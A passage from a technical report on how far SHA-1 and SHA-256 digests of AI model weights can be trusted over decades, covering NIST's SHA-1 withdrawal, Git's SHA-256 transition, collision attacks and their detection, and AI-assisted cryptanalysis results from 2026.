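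No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have gone further. Recent work on SHA-1 preimages uses SAT solvers, general-purpose programs that search for values satisfying many logical conditions. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) cites one such study, by Zaikin, which covers shortened versions of MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256. These studies aim to produce actual preimages, so they can attack only versions with far fewer steps than the theoretical attacks reach.

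Kelsey and Schneier's attack on very long files is therefore still the fastest known way to find a second preimage of full SHA-1 for a large weight file. It uses no flaw specific to SHA-1 and is far from practical.

MD5 has been tested for longer than SHA-1. Its first collision appeared in 2004, and today a phone can compute one. Researchers improved the preimage attack on full MD5 again in 2026, but the attack is still theoretical.

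## The withdrawal of SHA-1 and the standing of old SHA-1 digests

NIST has been withdrawing SHA-1 one use at a time since 2006. It started with signatures and time stamps, which depend on collision resistance, and left the uses that don't depend on it until last. The table lists the official dates alongside the attacks.

| Date | Event | Years after 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | NIST makes SHA-1 a federal standard | 0 |
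| February 2005 | First theoretical collision attack | 10 |
| March 2006 | NIST tells agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures and time stamps, by the end of 2010 at the latest | 11 |
| January 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures but tolerates it for three more years | 16 |
| End of 2013 | NIST bars new signatures made with SHA-1 | 18 |
| August 2015 | NIST repeats that agencies should make no new SHA-1 signatures or time stamps but may check old ones | 20 |
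| 2016 to 2017 | SHA-1 certificates for websites come to an end | 21 to 22 |
| February 2017 | First real collision | 22 |
| January 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 25 |
| December 2022 | NIST announces the end of SHA-1 for all uses | 27 |
| December 31, 2030 | NIST's deadline for completing the withdrawal | 35 |

SHA-1 was therefore 10 years old at the first theoretical attack and 22 at the first real collision, and it will be 35 when the withdrawal is complete. NIST acted in time for signatures, the most exposed use, since its ban on SHA-1 signatures took effect three years before anyone published a collision.

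NIST had meant to act sooner. NIST (2022) collects its old policy statements, and the one from March 2006 required agencies to use SHA-2 for signatures after 2010. NIST's *Transitions* (2011) moved the deadline to the end of 2013. The 2006 statement also allowed SHA-1 after 2010 only for deriving keys, generating random numbers, and HMAC, a checksum that two parties compute with a shared secret key. Collision attacks do not break HMAC, because an attacker without the key cannot compute the checksums. In September 2012 NIST also allowed SHA-1 for checking old signatures and time stamps, and the 2015 policy repeated the 2012 wording on SHA-1.

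Web certificates followed a separate schedule. Industry rules required certificate authorities to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016, although SecurityWeek's *NIST to Retire 27-Year-Old SHA-1 Cryptographic Algorithm* gives the end date as January 1, 2017. The major browsers stopped accepting them in the first half of 2017, around the time of the first collision.

### What remains to be done by 2030

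The 2022 announcement covers all remaining uses of SHA-1. NIST plans to remove SHA-1 from the Secure Hash Standard by publishing a new edition, FIPS 180-5, and to revise SP 800-131A, its guide to permitted algorithms. Federal agencies may buy only encryption products that contain tested components, called validated modules. The announcement gave vendors eight years' notice that after 2030 NIST will not let agencies buy modules that still use SHA-1. The SHA-1 specification will remain available for handling older records, so the official in 2046 should still be able to look up how to compute a SHA-1 digest, even if no approved product does so.

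NIST's formal documents lag behind its announcement that it will withdraw SHA-1. In *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023), NIST confirmed that it would remove SHA-1 from the standard, but it had not started drafting the revision. Its announcement page, updated in April 2026, still listed the revised standard, FIPS 180-5, as a plan, and no draft appears to have come out by early December. The new edition of SP 800-131A, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), is also still a draft, so the 2019 edition remains in force. NIST meant to match the guide to its schedule for quantum-resistant algorithms. Moody and colleagues completed that schedule in October 2026, so at least that reason for waiting no longer applies.

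NIST is also removing SHA-1 from individual guidelines. On November 19, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a revision of its advice on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. NIST expects to deprecate or forbid the remaining combinations of algorithms in TLS 1.2 that include SHA-1.

### Installed software and the case of Git

Publishing a new hash function is much easier than installing it everywhere. In *Deploying a New Hash Algorithm*, written soon after the 2005 attack, Steven Bellovin and Rescorla examined several major internet protocols and found that their designers had not properly prepared for a change of hash function. Two computers can use a new function only if both support it, and they need a way to find out whether they do. Until nearly everyone has updated, a program that drops the old function can no longer communicate with some of its users.

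Git has an additional problem because it also uses digests as names. Every commit contains the digest of the commit before it, so a project that changes its hash function renames every file and version in its history. Old names cited in reports, emails or programs then have to be translated into new ones. Linus Torvalds chose SHA-1 for Git in April 2005, about two months after researchers had announced the first attack on it.

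More than 21 years later, SHA-1 is still Git's default. The Git project plans to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, according to its list of breaking changes, if the libraries, applications and hosting sites that work with Git are ready. It has no plan to drop SHA-1 from existing repositories, so most Hugging Face revisions recorded so far will remain SHA-1 digests even if the default changes.

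Git can already create SHA-256 repositories, but unfinished work on letting them exchange data with SHA-1 repositories has held up the release of Git 3.0. In September 2025 the developer brian m. carlson told the Git mailing list that this work would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 existed. Meeting the planned date would have required up to 75 patches per release cycle, which he called unrealistic without more contributors. In the discussion that followed, the Git mailing list's *When should we release Git 3.0?* (2025), one participant reported that the hosting software Gitea accepted SHA-256 repositories but GitHub rejected them. In *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*, Corbet (2025) still expected version 3.0 during 2026.

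Git 3.0 will not arrive in 2026. *Git 2.55* (2026), an account of the June release, lists a compatibility layer between SHA-1 and SHA-256 among the parts now written in the programming language Rust. In *This Week in Source Control*, Nesbitt (2026) reported on December 2 that a preview of version 2.98 was out, which its release notes call the "antepenultimate" release before 3.0. At Git's usual pace of about four releases a year, version 3.0 should come out in 2027. The same week's news included a faster implementation of SHA-1 for Git on Windows, so Git's developers evidently expect people to keep using SHA-1 for some time.

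Some experts think Git should not switch to SHA-256 at all. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, argues that the change will take up a great deal of everyone's time for almost no practical benefit. He writes that nobody has ever seen two files in Git collide by accident, and that an attacker who prepares a collision must first win people's trust with the harmless file.

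Chacon's argument is stronger for source code than for model weights. Programmers read the code they accept and would notice a block of random-looking bytes in a source file, but nobody reads weights. The maker of a model is also often the person an audit is meant to check, and a dishonest developer would win the auditor's trust with a harmless file anyway. So even if Chacon is right about most Git projects, an auditor should not follow his advice for records of models.

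### What late withdrawal cost with MD5

MD5 shows what can happen when software keeps using a hash function after attacks become practical. Researchers published the first MD5 collision in August 2004. Four years later, some certificate authorities were still signing with MD5, including VeriSign's RapidSSL brand. In December 2008 a team of researchers announced that it had bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL and transferred the signature to a forged one that let it act as a certificate authority. The team set the forged certificate's expiry date in the past to prevent misuse. VeriSign stopped issuing MD5 certificates under the RapidSSL brand within hours, which suggests that technical obstacles had not been the main reason for the delay.

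The Flame spyware exploited MD5's weakness in a real attack. Its makers got their forged signature through a Microsoft licensing service that still issued certificates signed with MD5. When researchers discovered Flame in 2012, almost eight years had passed since the first MD5 collision and more than three since the RapidSSL forgery. Microsoft had moved its main products away from MD5 but had overlooked this service. Organizations that publish many kinds of record can easily make the same mistake with SHA-1.

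No one has publicly documented a comparable attack with SHA-1. The main reason is probably that browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates nearly three years before Leurent and Peyrin produced their chosen-prefix collision, whereas they still accepted MD5 certificates when MD5 was attacked.

Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* compares Git to VeriSign's certificates. Git's developers believed that collisions alone could not hurt their users, but nobody had proved it. A proof would at least have to list its assumptions, for example that the signer chooses the whole content of a file. That assumption did not hold for VeriSign's RapidSSL certificates, because customers chose part of the content and could predict the rest.

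### How long hash functions have lasted

The software developer Valerie Aurora has kept a chart of about ten well-known hash functions since 2007. It colors each function's years by how sound cryptographers considered it at the time. The table gives dates for eight of these functions, including MD4, Rivest's predecessor to MD5, and the European designs RIPEMD and RIPEMD-160.

| Hash function | Published | First published collision | Years without a collision |
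|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 1990 | 1996 | 6 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 12 |
| RIPEMD | 1992 | 2004 | 12 |
| SHA-0 | 1993 | 2004 | 11 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2017 | 22 |
| RIPEMD-160 | 1996 | None | 30 so far |
| SHA-256 | 2002 | None | 24 so far |
| SHA-3 | 2015 | None | 11 so far |

The five functions with collisions lasted 12.6 years on average. In *BLAKE2*, a 2014 thread on the Cryptography mailing list, one participant reached a similar figure by different reasoning. He estimated that experts would consider a good hash function weak after at most 15 years, and that nobody should rely on it until it had been publicly tested for 3 years, which left about 12 years of use. By that rule, experts should have considered SHA-256 weak by about 2017.

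The average is too low because it leaves out the functions that have survived. One simple correction assumes that every function has the same risk of failing each year. The eight functions have gone a combined 128 years without a collision, and five have failed, which makes one failure per 25.6 years. The probability that a function survives 20 years would then be e^(−20/25.6), or about 46%.

This figure depends on very little data. The collisions for MD5, RIPEMD and SHA-0 all appeared in August 2004, and all three functions have designs related to MD4. If they count as one function that failed after 12 years, the probability rises to about 56%. The later functions also benefited from what cryptographers learned from the earlier failures, which the calculation leaves out. Attacks on SHA-256 itself are much better evidence of its future than the average of its predecessors.

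The choice of functions and the definition of a lifetime matter as well. Another participant in the 2014 discussion objected that SHA-0 had lasted "about a month", and the first replied on the Cryptography mailing list that he had looked only at "the best of the best". NIST in fact replaced SHA-0 after two years because of a flaw that the National Security Agency had found but did not explain, and outsiders did not produce a collision until 2004. SHA-1's lifetime is 10, 22 or 35 years, depending on whether it ends with a theoretical attack, a collision or the official withdrawal. Anyone planning a record should use the shortest figure, because the theoretical attack was the first public sign that the record needed attention.

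All these lifetimes also concern collisions. Electric Coin Company's survey of published attacks found that second-preimage attacks have almost never defeated a widely studied hash function. In a second table, on how people react as a hash function weakens, Aurora makes fun of non-experts who respond to the first collision by explaining that only second preimages count. Their claim is correct for a download checksum from an honest developer.

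According to a later row of the same table, researchers stop attacking a function once everyone assumes it is weak, because nobody will publish the result. While many people are looking for a second preimage for SHA-1, the lack of a published one is strong evidence that it is hard to find, but that evidence will weaken as they lose interest. Researchers have not yet lost interest even in MD5, and they improved the preimage attack on it as recently as 2026.

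### What a SHA-1 digest from 2010 still proves

Suppose a laboratory trained a speech-recognition model in 2010 and recorded the SHA-1 digest of its weights. An official now has a file that matches this digest. What the match proves depends on whether the official can show when the digest was recorded, and on whether the laboratory made the file honestly.

| | Honest maker | Distrusted maker |
|---|---|---|
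| Digest provably from 2010 | Strong evidence, because a substitute file would need a second preimage | Fairly good evidence, unless the maker was very rich or had a secret attack |
| Date unproven | As good as the other evidence that the digest really came from the maker | Little evidence, because the maker could have prepared two files at any time since 2020 |

The first case is the reason NIST lets agencies check old signatures and time stamps. An honest maker in 2010 had no second file with the same digest to swap in later, and no attack published since then lets an outsider make one. Everyone who contributed to the file must have been honest, including any contractor whose part went into it unchanged.

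A SHA-1 digest from 2010 is hard to judge if the laboratory itself is under suspicion, because the theoretical attack had been public for five years but the first published collision was still seven years away. Extending Walker's forecast back to 2010 puts the cost of a plain collision at about $7 million, which a government could have afforded. But exchanging one model for a completely different one required a chosen-prefix collision, and even the best such attack published by 2013 needed tens of thousands of times as much work as a plain collision. The laboratory would have needed a secret discovery comparable to the one used in Flame.

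An unproven date removes this protection. Suppose a company in 2021 sent a model with a cover page dated 2010 to an auditor who still signed SHA-1 digests. The auditor's signature would be genuine, but the company could have used the 2020 attack to prepare a second model with the same digest beforehand. The false date would hide that possibility. Barker and Roginsky give this kind of signature as an example of the growing risk in old algorithms. It supposedly dates from when the algorithm was acceptable, but there is no way to verify when the signer made it.

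NIST's 2024 draft puts old SHA-1 signatures in a category called "legacy use". Software may process such a signature, but by default it should treat the signed data as no more trustworthy than unprotected data, and it should normally display a warning before anyone relies on the result. Unsigned digests, like the laboratory's, would join this category after 2030.

Barker and Roginsky describe one possible exception, when someone has independent assurance, such as from local log files, that the signature existed before the algorithm lost its approval. Even then, the official has to ask how well the logs were protected. A SHA-1 digest has only 40 characters, so it can be printed in a report, and a copy that a library received in 2010 would prove without any cryptography that the digest existed by then. A digital time stamp is less convincing if its own signature depends on SHA-1.

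Proof of a SHA-1 digest's date helps only if the digest was made before the relevant attack became public. Mistral AI released Mistral 7B by torrent in September 2023, more than three years after the chosen-prefix attack was published. The SHA-1 digest in the torrent link still protects the weights against substitution by outsiders. But if a court had to consider whether Mistral itself had prepared two versions with the same digest, proof of the 2023 date would not settle the question.

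### Recognizing files made by the known attacks

If the file still exists, an auditor can examine it for traces of an attack. A method Stevens published in 2013 can detect whether someone made a file as half of a colliding pair, even without the other half.

The method works because the known attacks on SHA-1 use only a small number of difference patterns. For each block of the file, the program goes through these patterns and does the following:

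1. Assume that the block has a twin that differs from it in the way the pattern requires.
2. Calculate the twin and the running values that SHA-1 would have had before and after processing it.
3. Compare the twin's running value after the block with the file's own.

The two values will practically never match in an ordinary file. If they do, the program has found the end of a collision attack. It can detect the attack from either of the two colliding files, whether the archive received the harmless model or the harmful one.

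In 2017, Stevens and Dan Shumow made the program much faster by having it skip blocks that fail a few simple conditions every attack of a given pattern must meet. Git adopted the program the same year and refuses any file in which it detects a collision attack. The faster code for Windows that Nesbitt reported also includes the check. The program gives every ordinary file its normal SHA-1 digest, so old records remain usable.

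This makes a distrusted maker's record considerably more reliable. Anyone with the Mistral 7B weights could run the program on the pieces listed in the torrent. An alarm would be strong evidence of fraud. If the program found nothing, Mistral could have prepared a second version only with a method the program does not recognize. The auditor needs the complete file for this test because a digest alone does not show how someone made the file.

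The program can recognize some unpublished attacks. Stevens developed a similar method for MD5 and applied it to Flame's forged certificate. He reconstructed the relevant part of the missing certificate that collided with it and showed that Flame's makers had used an unknown variant of the published attack. The variant was close enough to the known attacks to leave the same kind of trace. The program would miss an attack based on an entirely new pattern.

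A generic collision search would also get past the detection program because it leaves no pattern to detect, but it would require a network computing SHA-1 hashes on the scale of Bitcoin's. Git's developers rely on the program against today's attacks, but they expect researchers to find more and give this as a reason for moving new repositories to SHA-256.

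## How SHA-256 and its alternatives stand against cryptanalysis

Nobody has published an attack on full SHA-256 that finds collisions or preimages faster than a generic search. The best collision attack covers 38 of the 64 steps in which SHA-256 processes each block of a file, which leaves a margin of 26 steps. The record had been 31 steps for more than 12 years before researchers added seven between February and June 2026.

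### Collision attacks on shortened SHA-256

Collision attacks on SHA-256, like those on SHA-1, use patterns of differences between two messages. SHA-256 expands the 16 32-bit words in each block into 64 words, one for each step, but an attacker can choose only 16 of them freely. The attacker can therefore control the pattern through part of the calculation but has to leave the rest to chance, and every additional step makes success less likely.

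Florian Mendel and two colleagues set the previous record in 2013 with an attack on 31 steps that needed 2^65.5 computations and a lot of memory. They also found a real collision for 28 steps. The first real collision for 31 steps followed in 2024. According to *The first practical collision for 31-step SHA-256*, the search took 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads and used almost no memory.

Going beyond 31 steps required new "local collisions", stretches of the calculation in which differences enter and then cancel. Cryptographers had always constructed these by hand. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for them and reached 37 steps. In May, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended practical attacks from 31 steps to 35. A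 few days later, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 38 steps of SHA-256 (the 39 in the title refers to SHA-512).

| Published | Steps, out of 64 | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28 | Small | Real collision |
| 2013 | 31 | 2^65.5 | Theoretical |
| 2024 | 31 | 1.2 hours on 64 threads | Real collision |
| February 2026 | 37 | Less than 2^128 | Theoretical |
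| May 2026 | 35 | Small enough to run | Practical attack |
| June 2026 | 36 | 2^58.1 | Practical, by the authors' estimate |
| June 2026 | 38 | 2^104.3 | Theoretical |

The 36-step attack needs about a thirtieth as many hash computations as the SHA-1 collision of 2017. The 38-step attack would take the Bitcoin network about 760 years. Between 36 and 38 steps, each step multiplies the work by about nine million on average, compared with a factor of 3 to 11 in the attacks on shortened SHA-1. Li and colleagues found that their method no longer beats a generic search at 39 steps, because the part left to chance becomes too unlikely to succeed. More computing power alone will therefore not extend this method to the remaining steps. Someone would have to find a better method, as Zhang and colleagues did in February.

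### SHA-1 at the same age

SHA-256 turned 24 in 2026. When SHA-1 was 24, in 2019, the Google and CWI team's collision was already two years old.

| Age in years | SHA-1, best attack | SHA-1, real collision | SHA-256, best attack | SHA-256, real or practical collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 80 of 80 steps | 64 | 31 of 64 steps | 28 |
| 16 | 80 | 75 | 31 | 28 |
| 22 | 80 | 80 | 31 | 31 |
| 24 | 80 | 80 | 38 | 35 |

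SHA-256 has held up much better than SHA-1 had at every age, partly because of its design. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as a strengthened SHA-1 with a more complex inner function. Each SHA-256 step computes two new words of the running value from the previous eight, while a SHA-1 step computes one new word from five. SHA-256 also uses addition when it expands a block into more words, which makes differences between two inputs harder to predict. SHA-1 expands a block using only rotation and XOR (which compares two strings bit by bit).

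### Why counting steps can mislead

SHA-1's history is the best argument against relying on this comparison. In January 2005, Vincent Rijmen and Elisabeth Oswald published a collision attack on 53 of its 80 steps, or 66%. The next month, Wang, Yin and Yu announced an attack on all 80. The 38-step attack on SHA-256 covers 59% of its steps, so by this measure SHA-256 is only slightly better off today than SHA-1 was that January.

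The number of steps also depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

| Goal | Steps of SHA-256 | Practical? |
|---|---|---|
| Two files with the same digest | 38 | No, but practical for 35 |
| The same, with a starting value of the attacker's choice | 39 | Yes |
| A preimage | 47 | No |
| Four related inputs whose outputs cancel | 47 | Yes |

The second result comes from *New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2*, a paper listed in a news item from the cryptologists' association IACR (2024). It does not threaten stored hashes, since SHA-256 has a fixed starting value. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, extended the record for preimage attacks from 45 steps to 47. They call their results the first improvements on theoretical attacks on SHA-2 in a decade, though Zhang and colleagues published improvements in the same month. Preimage attacks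 can cover more steps than collision attacks partly because they count as successful even if they need only slightly less than 2^256 work, whereas a collision attack has to stay below 2^128.

The last row dates from 2011, when Biryukov, Lamberger and colleagues found four inputs to SHA-256's inner function whose outputs cancel in a way that would be extremely unlikely if the function behaved randomly. Nobody has turned this into a collision in the 15 years since, but the result shows that differences can still behave predictably after 47 steps. Biryukov and colleagues concluded that, by this test, SHA-256 had a much lower security margin than most finalists in the SHA-3 competition.

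### SHA-384, SHA-512, SHA-3 and BLAKE3

SHA-512 works like SHA-256 but with 64-bit words and 80 steps. SHA-384 is SHA-512 with a different starting value and a shortened digest. As late as 2015, collision attacks on SHA-512 reached only 27 steps. The two 2026 papers by Li, Liu and colleagues extended practical attacks to 35 steps and theoretical ones to 39. The 39-step attack takes 2^178 operations, compared with 2^256 for a generic search. The best collision attack therefore covers just under half of SHA-512's steps. Guo and colleagues' preimage attack reaches 51 steps.

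SHA-384 thus has a somewhat wider margin than SHA-256 and a longer digest. It would not be a safe alternative if SHA-2 had a fundamental flaw, because the two functions share nearly all of their design and most of the new methods of 2026 worked on both.

SHA-3 has a different design. It processes data in 24 rounds, each of which mixes a running value of 1,600 bits. In 2022, a team that included Jian Guo described a collision attack on 6 of the 24 rounds of SHAKE128, a close relative of the standard SHA-3 functions, that needs 2^123.5 computations. For SHA3-256, the version with 256-bit digests, the team's 6-round attack needs a quantum computer. A SHA-3 round does far more work than a SHA-256 step, so an attack on a quarter of SHA-3's rounds isn't directly comparable to one on 59% of SHA-256's steps.

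BLAKE3 derives from BLAKE2s but has seven rounds instead of ten. Its designers accepted a thinner security margin to make it faster, since they considered the older design needlessly cautious. Espitau, Fouque and Karpman, whose preimage attack on SHA-1 reaches 62 steps, could find preimages for only 2.75 rounds of BLAKE and BLAKE2. This supports the designers' view, although BLAKE3 dates from 2020 and has had a quarter of the public testing that SHA-256 has. The extra speed matters to someone who hashes terabytes every day, but an auditor who hashes a model once has little reason to accept a thinner margin for it.

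### AI as a cryptanalyst

Specialists reached these figures with solver programs and a great deal of patience. Only a few such specialists exist, and AI could add far more labor than they can supply. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

The first was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST. Mythos found a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical object underlying HAWK. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK-256, the smallest version. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. HAWK's main advantage was its efficiency, so the longer keys probably end its chances of becoming a standard.

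The second attack concerns AES, the most widely used encryption algorithm. AES-128 encrypts data in 10 rounds, and Mythos improved an attack on a 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. Earlier attacks had to try 256 possible values at one stage, but Mythos made the result independent of which value is used. The attack remains impossible in practice because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

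AES isn't a hash function, but cryptographers class both it and SHA-256 as symmetric designs. These repeat a round of simple operations many times and have no secret shortcut built in, unlike the public-key schemes used for signatures. An 800-fold improvement to the 38-step attack on SHA-256 would cut the time the Bitcoin network needs for it from 760 years to about one, but the attack would still cover only 38 steps.

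The cost of these results, about $100,000 of computing each, may matter more than the results themselves. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, and the person supervising it was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For AES, Mythos initially treated improvement as impossible, and an Anthropic researcher had to keep prompting it to continue, but gave it no technical advice. Checking the AES attack took two researchers nearly a month. If a company can buy a week of competent cryptanalysis at that price, it can afford many more attempts on SHA-256 than academics have ever made.

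Anthropic also reported improving known attacks on SHA-1 by a factor of less than ten, but did not specify which kind of attack. If the improvement applies to collision attacks, the cost of finding a collision could fall from $11,000 to little more than $1,000.

### Hash functions in CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measures such abilities systematically with 191 tasks in which an AI model has to break a real cryptographic design. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic. A model succeeds only if it submits a program that carries out the attack. The designs include 50 hash functions, all of which lost the SHA-3 competition. BLAKE, the ancestor of BLAKE3, is among them, but SHA-2, SHA-3 and BLAKE3 are not.

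The five models tested, including Claude Mythos 5, had success rates of 65% to 86% on designs that people had already broken, across all types of algorithm. Some of the broken hash functions were very weak. In Khichidi-1, for example, the running value collapses to a single 32-bit word, so an attacker can find a collision after about 2^16 attempts. Only Mythos 5 broke two other hash functions, Boole and EnRUPT, which required more programming.

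Models found no design flaws in full-strength hash functions that people had not already broken in practice. They beat two of these functions, Blender and Twister, but only by exploiting mistakes in the designers' sample programs. The Twister program skipped parts of the input. A similar mistake in an auditor's software would let someone change the skipped weights without changing the digest.

The models had more success with deliberately weakened versions. Most models found collisions for FSB at all three levels of weakening. Mythos 5 also broke Arirang, NaSHA and Waterfall at the hardest level. For shortened versions of Skein and MD6, two of the better-regarded entries, it started a general search program that did not finish in time.

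FSB is unusual among hash functions because it relies on a well-defined mathematical problem from the theory of error-correcting codes. The models' success with it fits the view that AI will do best where there is structure to exploit. But time limits also kept scores down. Fluri and colleagues report that failed attempts usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time before producing a working program, and that Mythos 5 pulled ahead of the others when it had more computing time. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which attacks were easy in mid-2026 than of the limits of what the models could do.

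### The case that hash functions will hold

Within days of Anthropic's announcement, two well-known cryptographers explained why they were not worried about designs like SHA-256. Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Green, 2026) that designers of symmetric ciphers choose operations that are quick to perform and very hard to undo, and that more intelligence does not necessarily help anyone undo them. Green considers public-key cryptography much more exposed because it needs a mathematical problem that is easy to reverse only with secret information. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and too few people have studied them.

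Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, went further and predicted that language models would not break any established scheme. Jean-Philippe Aumasson helped design BLAKE3, so he knows the subject from the inside but also has a stake in the answer. His argument has five premises:

1. The overall construction of these functions is secure. If the inner part is sound, so is the whole.
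2. They have no mathematical structure. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of additions, rotations and XORs, and each kind of operation disrupts the patterns that would survive the others.
3. Almost every attack on them is a form of differential cryptanalysis. People have explored that field thoroughly, so AI is unlikely to find a new class of attack.
4. Differential cryptanalysis is partly experimental. Researchers often measure a bias without knowing why it exists, and a model would have to design, run and interpret such experiments.
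5. The functions have withstood thousands of hours of attack, most of which nobody published because it failed.

Aumasson allows for exceptions to the second premise. Designers gave some newer hash functions, such as Poseidon, an algebraic structure on purpose because it helps with certain kinds of proof. He also mentions VSH, whose designers used number theory to prove it collision resistant. The structure that made this proof possible also turned out to make preimages easy to find.

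### SHA-1 as a counterexample

In 2004, someone could have made nearly the same case for SHA-1. A proof showed that the whole function was secure if its inner part was. It consisted of additions, rotations and simple logical operations, and cryptographers already knew differential cryptanalysis well. It had survived nine years of attack.

The proof did not help because the weakness was in the inner part, and SHA-256 depends on its inner part in the same way. It is also hard to verify in advance that a function has no structure. SHA-1 expands each block regularly enough that attackers could predict how differences would spread, and outsiders took ten years to exploit this fully. For SHA-256, we can say only that nobody has found usable structure in it yet.

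SHA-1's history also makes it less reassuring that most attacks are differential, because Wang, Yin and Yu succeeded by making much better use of a known class of attack. Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of advance in 2026 by replacing hand-made components with an automated search. Green and Aumasson both note that the AI results so far extend existing methods, and Green thinks AI excels at this sort of thorough work with known tools. If existing methods could reach six more steps of SHA-256, they may be able to reach further.

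The need for experiments looks like a weak obstacle. Mythos ran its own computational experiments for both of its July attacks. Experiments add to the work of finding an attack, but an AI agent can run them around the clock.

Aumasson's appeal to long testing is stronger, particularly for SHA-256. SHA-256 has already lasted more than twice as long as SHA-1 did before its first theoretical break, even though cryptographers have attacked it with the methods that broke SHA-1. Their attacks still work only when 26 of its steps are left out. The argument is weaker for BLAKE3, and Aumasson has long said that most designs use more rounds than they need. If AI does improve differential attacks, the functions with the fewest spare rounds will be the first at risk.

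Aumasson's prediction is about practical attacks on established schemes. It is enough for anyone choosing a hash function for the next few years, but it gives the auditor less assurance, because the digest has to withstand attacks by whatever AI systems exist in 2046.

### AI progress since July

Green thought AI might eventually make real progress against symmetric designs using entirely new techniques, but in July he saw no sign of the groundbreaking intuition this would require. He compared working with the models to wading in a pond where the ground suddenly drops away, and said he could feel the edge moving outward.

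AI has come a long way since then. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* (Wheatley, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician revealed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. That makes it hard to maintain that AI can only recombine known tools. But the Riemann hypothesis is rich in structure, so the proof doesn't contradict the claim that SHA-256 has little structure for even a brilliant attacker to exploit. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses without naming an algorithm. These also seem to fit Green's view, since The Hacker News quotes Mozilla's understanding that they concern at least one public-key system.

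In late November, several leading cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose such discoveries. One member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, called some of the rumors about AI breaking cryptography "flat out wrong", but still asked researchers to test existing systems with the best models before attackers do. He also thinks that designers have too often favored efficiency over caution, and should have a second and third plan ready before the first one fails. Shafi Goldwasser likewise recommends choosing key and parameter sizes that will withstand AI-driven improvements in cryptanalysis, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She co-founded a company that sells cryptographic products, but following her advice for a digest takes almost no extra resources.

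Green expects AI to help designers build stronger ciphers as well as attack existing ones. Better hash functions would help protect future records, but they would not strengthen a digest that an auditor published in 2026, which is only as strong as the function that produced it.

### Official advice for the years after 2030

National security agencies disagree about whether SHA-256 is good enough after 2030, although none of them reports a flaw in it.

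| Authority | SHA-256 after 2030 | SHA-384 after 2030 | How far ahead it commits itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, United States | Acceptable | Acceptable | "2031 and beyond", with no end date |
| NSA, for US national security systems | Not acceptable for general hashing | Acceptable | Sets dates for changing over, none for expiry |
| BSI, Germany | Recommended | Recommended | About six years, with a possible extension |
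| ASD, Australia | Not approved | Approved | Ends approval of SHA-256 in 2030, with no end date for SHA-384 |

In its 2020 guide to managing cryptographic keys, NIST accepts a security strength of 128 bits for 2031 and later, which is exactly what SHA-256 provides against collisions. NIST gives no end date, so this is not a forecast that 128 bits will still be enough in 2046.

The National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing. The agency published it in 2022 to prepare for quantum computers and planned to complete the transition by 2035. The list allows SHA-256 only inside certain signature schemes. The requirement for longer digests predates CNSA 2.0, as the previous list already specified SHA-384.

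The Australian Signals Directorate has a similar policy for a wider group of users. In December 2024, it announced in its security manual for government bodies that it would stop approving SHA-256 and today's common public-key algorithms after 2030. SHA-384 and SHA-512 will remain approved. Quantum computers weaken hash functions far less than public-key schemes, so the SHA-256 deadline is more cautious than the published attacks require.

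Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends SHA-256, SHA-384, SHA-512 and the corresponding versions of SHA-3. It requires a strength of at least 120 bits, which SHA-256 meets with 128 bits of collision resistance. The BSI is open about how hard it is to predict how long an algorithm will stay secure. It revises its guideline every year, and the 2025 edition marks recommended algorithms for internet connections "2031+", where the plus sign means the BSI may extend the date.

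None of these documents gives an auditor an assurance for 2046. All four authorities accept SHA-384 after 2030, and it adds only 32 characters to the report. The auditor would have to compute the SHA-384 hash separately, since the OpenSSF signing software does not offer it.

None of this protects the record if someone finds a flaw common to all of SHA-2. Printing a SHA-3 digest of the same files beside the SHA-384 one would help, because a dishonest developer would then need two models that collide under both functions, whose designs are unrelated. Pairing MD5 with SHA-1 added little because attackers already had a shortcut for finding collisions in each, but nobody has published such a shortcut for full SHA-384 or full SHA-3.

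## Signatures and time stamps around the digest

A second digest from an unrelated hash function strengthens the link between the auditor's report and the weights, but it does not show who wrote the report or when. In a provenance record, the digest supports the claim that the record is about these particular weights, while the signature, log entry and time stamp support the separate claim that a certain party approved the digest by a certain date.

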